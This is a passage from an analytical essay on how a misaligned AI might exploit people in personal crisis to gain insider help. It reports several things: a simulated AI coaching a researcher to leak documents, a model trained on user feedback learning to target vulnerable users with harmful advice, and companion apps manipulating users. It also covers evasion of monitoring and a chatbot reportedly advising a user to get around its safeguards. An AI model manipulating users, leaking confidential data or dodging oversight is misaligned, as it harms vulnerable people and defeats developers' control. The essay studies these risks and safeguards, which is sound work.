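Lynch and colleagues also describe a simulation that comes closer to an AI gaining an insider's help. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a fictional team at Anthropic. Atlas found evidence that the company was about to exaggerate how safe a new model was. It raised this with the team and then with the company's leaders, who said they had seen the files and were confident in the result.

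After the launch, a colleague resigned and the evidence disappeared from a shared folder. Atlas tried to alert outsiders but could not reach them. In its private reasoning, it then considered which colleagues might act, and described Jenny, a junior researcher, as "scared but possibly willing to act". It gave her evidence, told her how a person could get the information out, and promised every document it had if she decided to go ahead. Atlas helped her word a question, which she eventually posted to researchers at other companies.

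Atlas met several of the conditions. It sought human help, knew what Jenny could do that it could not, and offered her support and a sense that she was doing right. But Jenny's distress came from the dispute itself, and Atlas did not exploit a divorce or a debt. She often started the conversations. Atlas also warned her that she could lose her job and said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career. Lynch and colleagues see moral conflict in its reasoning rather than calculated manipulation.

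Another AI played Jenny, so the simulation does not show how a frightened person would respond. The researchers had also searched for scenarios in which models misbehave. When they ran a version of this scenario 20 times on each of 13 models, the model itself leaked confidential information in nine of the 260 runs, or about 3%. They had no reliable way to count how often a model coached a person to leak it, although runs with two other models showed similar or more overt conduct.

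The case is uncomfortable because Atlas's concern was legitimate. In the MAP-IT model of insider threat, an employee can harm an organization for prosocial reasons, and an AI with a good argument could persuade someone to do this without lying. Jenny would probably have described herself as a whistleblower rather than an AI's helper.

### Learning which users to manipulate

People tell chatbots about most of the stressors in the critical-path model, so noticing a crisis is probably the easiest condition for an AI to meet. The AI would also need to know what the same person has access to, which is harder to learn. A user may tell a personal chatbot all about his marriage but never mention where he works. An assistant on an employer's network may be able to see what each user can open, but employees are likely to confide in it less. Employees of AI companies may be the most exposed, since many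 of them probably use the same company's models at work and at home.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn to single out vulnerable users without being told to. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, who gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model on the best- and worst-rated replies and repeated the process.

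In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as going back to drugs. Some users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The others were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and to give the others appropriate advice.

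Two attempts to prevent this had limited success. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little, even when it made up 75% of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings but backfired in a travel-booking one, where the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed little difference between the manipulative models and the original.

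The experiment supports the claim that a model can pick out vulnerable people and treat them differently, but it involved no real users. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, and training on longer ones was unstable. Vulnerability may also be much harder to recognize in a real person than in a description written for an experiment.

The training rewarded approval, not recruitment. A chatbot trained this way might tell a user that his boss is a fool because the user likes hearing it. That could deepen his grievance and move him further along the critical path, but the chatbot would still have no use for his access. To learn recruitment the same way, a model would have to be rewarded for obtaining help, and insiders who give such help would be far too rare to provide much reward. A model could more plausibly come to recruit people through planning, as Mythos 5 seems to have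 done when it needed someone to approve its code.

The models' written reasoning does not show whether they had an aim. Williams and colleagues found that this reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The justifications could be sincere errors, excuses that training had reinforced, or text with little connection to how the models reached their answers.

### Can an AI change what people do?

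*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, India and the United States. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push them toward one side, while others read cards that favored one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their view, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

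The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave another version the same goal but no such instruction, and told it not to deceive.

| Subject | Effect of the two versions compared with the cards |
|---|---|
| Public policy | Both changed more people's views, and neither clearly did better than the other |
| Investment | Both changed more people's views, and the manipulative version did better at strengthening a view people already held |
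| Health supplements | The manipulative version reversed more people's views, while the other did worse than the cards at strengthening existing ones |

On public policy, 30.3% of the manipulative version's messages contained at least one of the tactics, compared with 8.8% of the other version's. Using the tactics more often did not reliably make the AI more persuasive. An AI that sounds helpful and well informed might influence an insider as much as one that frightens him, and it would be harder to spot.

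These participants were paid strangers in a short conversation. The worst they could do was waste a few dollars, and none of them had to betray an employer. No ethics board would allow researchers to find people in the middle of a divorce and try to talk them into a crime, so experiments like this will always differ greatly from a real attempt to recruit an insider in crisis.

It is also unclear how much a persuader gains from knowing about someone's troubles. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and others, which found that messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, and a 2025 study by Hackenburg and others, which found only small effects from tailoring. Neither result concerns people in crisis, who may be easier to influence because they badly want a way out.

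Research on companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, is closer to the emotional side of the problem. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes six tactics that chatbots used when someone tried to say goodbye, such as pleading or ignoring the farewell. Apps from five of the six companies studied used such tactics. People exposed to them stayed longer and sent more messages than people who weren't, though staying a few minutes longer is a very small favor compared with the help a misaligned AI might need. The related paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), asked 1,186 Americans how they would react to such farewells, because a tactic that keeps people chatting may also make them want to leave the app for good.

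Levy, Yang and Pelrine asked eight experts to judge five scenarios in which an AI persuades people at an AI company to weaken their control over it. In one, a security engineer grows attached to an AI and helps it. On average across the scenarios, the experts estimated that a harmful decision would be about 20 to 30 percentage points more likely with a misaligned AI than with a well-behaved one. They disagreed widely about which scenarios were most dangerous, and about whether an emotional bond could be quite effective. The average is little more than informed guesswork, because there were so few experts and they had no cases to learn from.

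### People who act for a chatbot

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes people who took up a chatbot's cause outside any experiment. Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners had begun posting on behalf of a chatbot persona, a character the model had adopted in their conversations. The owners published the persona's manifestos, campaigned for AI rights, and shared text meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats. Most cases seemed to start with OpenAI's GPT-4o in the spring of 2025.

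OpenAI retired GPT-4o that August, and some of these users grieved as if a friend or partner had died. The company brought it back a few days later, after users campaigned for its return. The campaign was lawful, and many of those who joined may just have preferred the product, but it shows that attachment to a model can lead people to defend it against its own developer.

Lopez considers several explanations, including that the personas deliberately tried to gain influence, but thinks the harmful pattern most likely emerged mostly without a plan. One reader replied that the users may simply believe they are helping a sentient being in trouble, which would make their behavior misguided altruism. Lopez answered that many are also motivated by the inflated sense of importance the chatbot gives them. Both motives are also familiar from the study of spies.

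The kind of people the personas attracted is a clue to whether they had an aim. A deliberate recruiter should favor people with access, as Dickson Yeo did, while a model that has merely learned to please people should attract whoever is receptive, whatever their job. Lopez found teenagers, grandmothers, homeless people and successful software developers, which looks much more like a side effect of learning to please than deliberate recruitment. Lopez lists drug use, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as common factors, but not divorce or debt. However, Lopez chose accounts that fitted the pattern and had no comparison group, so any of these factors may be misleading.

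A lawsuit alleges a far more serious case. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel planning, Queenie Wong reported for the Los Angeles Times. His family says the chatbot adopted a romantic persona he had not requested and that he began carrying out missions to free it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. According to the suit, he seemed to regard it as his closest ally (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He later killed himself, and his father sued Google in March 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*).

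These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. If they are accurate, a man took serious risks for a chatbot that could not pay or protect him. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that he had any access an AI could use, and missions based on a delusion could not have freed anything. The missions look more like a fantasy that the chatbot and its user built together than a plan to gain a useful helper.

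### An AI compared with a foreign service

As a recipient of secrets, an AI would have some advantages over a foreign intelligence service, and some serious disadvantages.

| | Foreign intelligence service | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | The insider must find the service, or the service must find him | The insider may already talk to it every day |
| Knowledge of his troubles | A recruiter usually has to build a friendship first | The user may describe them as they happen |
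| Payment | Cash, such as the $10,000 that Michael Schena collected in Peru | Possible only if the AI controls money |
| Protection | It can resettle an agent, as East Germany did with Jeffrey Carney | It has no territory and cannot issue a passport |
| Records | Both sides try to leave none | The company that runs it usually keeps the conversation |
| Continuity | A handler can be replaced by a colleague | An update or retirement may end the relationship |

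A chatbot's availability matters most in a short crisis. It could have kept Carney company on the night he crossed into East Berlin, and might well have calmed him down. A misaligned chatbot could instead have encouraged him when he was thinking least about the consequences.

Lack of money would make it harder for an AI to recruit an insider, but not impossible. Lynch and colleagues mention an AI agent that runs a profitable office shop, so some systems already handle funds. An AI could also promise a reward later, but an insider would have little reason to believe it. An AI would be unlikely to recruit someone like Brian Regan, who wanted $13 million, but it would have a better chance with someone who mainly wants to feel valued. David Charney thought that spies gain, among other things, a person who values them.

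An insider might also help an AI unasked, out of attachment or gratitude. Suppose an engineer at an AI company talks to one of its models every night after his wife leaves him, and believes it kept him alive. When the company announces that it will retire the model, he copies it to save it. The separation is the stressor and the announcement is the trigger. He fits the definition of a volunteer because he makes the first approach, except that he wants to help the company's own product rather than an outsider.

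The model in this example need not be misaligned. It may only have comforted him, or even urged him to see a doctor. Such a case needs fewer of the six conditions than deliberate recruitment, and the GPT-4o campaign makes it fairly believable. There is no public record of an insider who has done it.

Helping an AI may also feel less like betrayal. An insider who walks into an embassy knows he is betraying someone, but one who pastes a confidential document into a chat for advice about his boss may see it as a breach of office rules, or not think about it at all. By the time a misaligned AI asked for something more serious, he might already have something to hide, as Yeo's State Department recruit did.

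### Objections and replies

Nobody has observed an AI recruiting an insider through a personal crisis, although hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. This is good evidence that such recruitment is not common, since some of the people approached would surely have complained. It is weaker evidence about rare cases. Aldrich Ames spied for nine years before his arrest, and capable AI agents have existed for much less time. The UK institute had also never seen an agent target real people with deception during its tests before July 2026.

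Companies' records of conversations hinder an AI more than a human recruiter, who can meet his agent in a park. But a record helps only if someone examines it. If a model misbehaves with 2% of its users, a reviewer who reads 50 conversations chosen at random, each from a different user, has a 36% chance of seeing no misconduct (0.98⁵⁰). If it misbehaves with one user in 10,000, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. Software can search every conversation, but it can miss misconduct it wasn't designed to detect. People can also run some models on their own computers, where the developer keeps no record.

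Developers may not be looking for this problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares British guidance on human insiders with a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. The safety case relied on monitoring and controls to catch a misaligned AI's actions, but it did not cover the possibility that the AI might influence employees. One omission does not show that AI companies in general ignore this possibility. Dassanayake and colleagues think safety cases should address it explicitly.

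Training against manipulation is probably the strongest reason for optimism. The blackmail results show that a developer can find a serious fault and largely remove it within about a year. But the improvement may not carry over to every situation. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on similar scenarios, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Anthropic's models had also been passing the blackmail test for months when Mythos 5 tried to deceive a stranger.

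A person in crisis may also make a bad accomplice, because he may change his mind, confess to a friend, or make careless mistakes. A foreign intelligence service that wants years of reports has good reason to avoid him. But an AI might need only one act, such as changing a permission, and an unstable person can do that before he has second thoughts.

Failed approaches would be riskier for an AI than for a recruiter with a fake consultancy. In the earlier example, 4,000 people had both useful access and a serious crisis, and only 40 of them would help. An AI that approached them all would be refused 3,960 times, and a single report could lead its developer to investigate the model or withdraw it everywhere. An AI that planned well would therefore have a strong reason to wait or to choose very carefully whom to approach, though one that planned badly might try anyway, as the agent in the British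 test did when it pressed its case on a public website.

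## What gets a person in crisis off the path?

Employers can supply several of the critical-path model's mitigators, which lower an insider's risk by acting on different parts of the path. Debt counseling reduces a stressor, treatment for drinking addresses a predisposition, and a supportive supervisor who also sets limits can avoid the kind of abrupt handling that embittered Edward Lee Howard.

A new relationship can lower one person's risk and raise another's. The model's developers suggest that a new romance might lower someone's risk by making him feel less alone. But they also count a new relationship as a stressor, and it can leave a person with more expenses and more to hide. Aldrich Ames was planning to marry Rosario Casas when he first sold secrets.

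The model's developers acknowledge that they do not know which mitigating factors work. They leave the question of whether any single factor sharply reduces risk to future research, and they note that there are few systematic studies of how employers make cases worse.

Therapy is an example of why such research is difficult. Shaw writes that therapy often reduces risk, though in many cases it did not prevent an insider from doing harm. But people in therapy tend to have more serious troubles already. If they started with four times their colleagues' risk and therapy halved it, they would still offend twice as often as their colleagues, and therapy would look harmful.

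No published study appears to show that employee assistance, debt help or insider-risk casework reduces espionage. Espionage is so rare that an agency could hardly detect such an effect by counting spies. The rate used earlier was 20 spies among 1.2 million people with top secret clearances. If a program halved that rate, a trial would need about 2.9 million people in each of two groups, far more than hold such clearances, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

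Ordinary security violations are common enough to study. If 10% of troubled employees would commit one within two years without help, and help reduced that to 7% (both figures are invented), a trial with about 1,350 people in each group would be large enough to detect the difference. A large department could run such a trial by introducing a program at some sites before others. Fewer violations would be better evidence than exists now, though they would not prove that the program prevented espionage.

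### Why people hide their troubles

Assistance programs can't help employees who avoid them, and Irvin argues that employees do so because they think admitting a problem will damage their careers or their standing with colleagues. Someone who already resents his employer is even less likely to trust a counselor the employer pays. Irvin thinks this distrust is often justified where managers tolerate no mistakes.

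The formal rules are more lenient than many employees fear. Under the American clearance guidelines, officials may not draw a negative conclusion from mental health counseling alone. Defense Department figures for 2012 to 2020 show fewer than 100 denials or revocations on psychological grounds alone, out of several million decisions.

Those figures are reassuring, but most of the people counted had no psychological problem to consider. A worried employee needs to know what happened to people who disclosed one. The count also leaves out anyone who lost a clearance for a mixture of reasons, such as depression, drinking and debt, and anyone who kept the clearance but lost months of work or a good posting during a review. It doesn't cover bankruptcy, which Ronald Pelton resigned to conceal.

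An agency could publish figures for each kind of disclosure, including how long reviews took and how many people kept their jobs. It could also tell employees exactly what a counselor must pass on to the security office. Some employees would still keep quiet, but they would know the real risk when they decided.

### A way back for people who have begun spying

Someone who has already handed over secrets will usually go to prison if he confesses to his employer. David Charney, the psychiatrist who interviewed three imprisoned spies, wants the US government to create a National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation, where spies could turn themselves in. He modeled it on the federal witness protection program.

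According to Irvin, the spy would accept punishment and a lifelong agreement to cooperate. In return he would avoid a long prison term and public disgrace, and could hope to work again. Investigators would learn what he had given away and might use him against his handlers, who would not know he had confessed. The office would be independent of the intelligence agencies, because a spy who hates his agency is unlikely to surrender to it. Charney proposes in his white paper that the office itself should not be secret, presumably because a spy cannot turn to an office he has never heard of. It would also have branches for employee assistance and for helping people find other work.

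Critics may call this a "get out of jail free" card. Irvin replies that the spy would still face serious consequences, though milder ones than if he were caught. That reply is harder to accept when the spying has led to deaths, as Ames's betrayal of sources did. Yet if the office turned away every such spy, it would exclude some of those the government most needs to stop.

Promising spies a way out could also make it look safer to start spying. Charney's theory is that people deciding to spy are too panicked to weigh the consequences, so the office would matter only later, when they felt remorse. But if Project Slammer was right that remorse comes only after arrest, few would come forward. A foreign service could also order an agent to make a false confession and report on how the office worked.

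Secrecy about individual cases could also let agencies repeat past mistakes unnoticed. *Benefits of the NOIR Concept*, from NOIR4USA, the group Charney founded to promote the idea, lists avoiding embarrassing headlines as an advantage for agencies. But the public arrests of Ames and Robert Hanssen led to the reviews that exposed how badly their employers had handled the two men. A reconciliation office would therefore need to report its cases to an outside body, such as a congressional committee.

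The proposal is easiest to defend for people who have not yet passed on classified information. Irvin would open the office to employees who have been approached by a foreign intelligence service or have failed to report something that could hurt their careers. Dickson Yeo's State Department recruit, who feared for his pension after writing one report, might have used it. A trial limited to people who have not passed on secrets would avoid the hardest questions about punishment and show whether anyone would use the office.

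### How chatbots respond to distress

A person who will not talk to a counselor may still talk to a chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), ChatGPT should respond to a user in distress by trying to calm the situation, offering local crisis services, and encouraging him to contact a professional or someone he trusts. In the most serious cases, it should direct him to emergency help.

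In October 2025, OpenAI published test results for an updated GPT-5, along with estimates of how many users show signs of severe distress. By OpenAI's automated grading, the model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. In conversations about emotional reliance on the chatbot, the figure rose from 50% to 97%. The second result is more relevant to exploitation, because a user who relies on a chatbot for comfort has more reason to do what it asks. But OpenAI both set the standard and graded the answers, and the scores do not show whether real users got help. OpenAI also describes newer tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which are closer to how people confide over time.

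OpenAI treats danger to other people differently. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can ban the user, and they notify the police if they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The company also alerts parents in rare cases when a teenager seems acutely distressed. In April 2026 it planned to let adults name a trusted contact to be notified if the adult seemed to need support.

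### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The best-known test of such a policy involved violence rather than espionage. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

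OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. Software had detected the account and staff had reviewed it, but they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral to the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities released her name.

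Whether OpenAI's staff agreed with the decision is in dispute. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's critical article based on press reports. In a lawsuit filed in September, British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused. No court had tested that claim when Weichel (2026) described the suit in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*.

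The province also argues that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. A call would have given the police about eight months to act, but nobody can know what they would have found or been able to do. The ban ended the company's view of the account without ending the danger, a problem familiar from employers who dismiss a troubled insider.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria for referring accounts to the police some months before her letter. Staff could now refer an account even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and under the new criteria they would have referred the account banned in June. The letter does not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized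 to the town for not alerting the police.

The chatbot's replies may have been as serious a failure as the missing call. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered most of the conversations released on December 8, but withheld those about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had opposed the release. The company is also contesting a demand for documents from British Columbia's privacy commissioner, according to the same article.

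In June, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expressed an intention to commit suicide, harm himself or seriously injure someone else. The chatbot would also have to direct him to a crisis service with a human available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) says this is almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. In August, the bill was still at first reading (Parliament of Canada, 2026).

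### Should a chatbot report a troubled insider?

An insider thinking about selling secrets would not meet OpenAI's threshold for a referral, because he would not be threatening imminent physical harm. A government could demand a lower threshold for people with clearances, or ask AI companies to alert those people's employers. But most of the people reported would be loyal employees in trouble.

Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that 1,800 people with top secret clearances show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and that a chatbot could persuade a quarter of them, or 450, to see a doctor. If half of the 1,800 stopped confiding in the chatbot because it might report them, it would persuade 225 fewer, and employers would receive the names of the other 900. Even if all 20 future spies were among the 1,800 and half of them kept confiding, only ten of the 900 names would belong to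 future spies, who would also have the most reason to stop confiding.

Reports can harm the people they are meant to protect. According to Edelson, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. A report on an insider going through a divorce could get their clearance suspended. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that unclear duties and large fines give companies a reason to be overcautious. DLA Piper says the bill would require companies to publish their safety policies and statistics, not to report each incident, but a company that fears blame may report more anyway.

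Governments can already obtain some conversations through legal process. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in response to 62. It received 146 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. These numbers are tiny beside hundreds of millions of users, and they exclude referrals that OpenAI makes on its own initiative. But requests nearly doubled in six months, and someone who fears for his clearance may worry about disclosure even though the total is small.

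### Safeguards against exploitation

Limiting what a chatbot remembers would protect insiders without telling anyone about them. A company could let its chatbot remember that a user is divorcing but not that he administers a classified network, though the user would sometimes have to explain himself again.

Such limits make dangerous users harder to find, because, according to OpenAI, some risks become clear only across several conversations. A company could keep the full records for human reviewers and block the chatbot from retrieving them. That would only partly help, because OpenAI's monitoring tools include reasoning models, and a misaligned one could read the records that the chatbot can't.

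A developer could test for manipulation without using real users' secrets. It could invent two people with the same failing marriage, give only one of them access to the company's AI systems, and compare how the model treats them over many conversations. If the model encouraged only the person with access to depend on it, the developer would have a clear warning. The test would have to be large, because if a model did this once in 10,000 conversations, the developer would need to run about 30,000 for a 95% chance of it happening at least once. As with the blackmail tests, a model might also behave better if it recognized the test.

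Outsiders should be able to check the results, since a developer has reasons to play down a fault in its own product. Bill C-34 would let a new regulator give accredited researchers access to companies' data if they keep it confidential. They could study how a chatbot treats people in crisis without passing any names to an employer.

The bill's rule on manipulation is narrower. The law firm Torys (2026) explains that the rule covers techniques that encourage emotional attachment that leads a user "to withdraw socially or disconnect from reality". It might not apply if an AI persuaded a lonely engineer to change one permission while he still went to work every day and saw his friends at the weekend.
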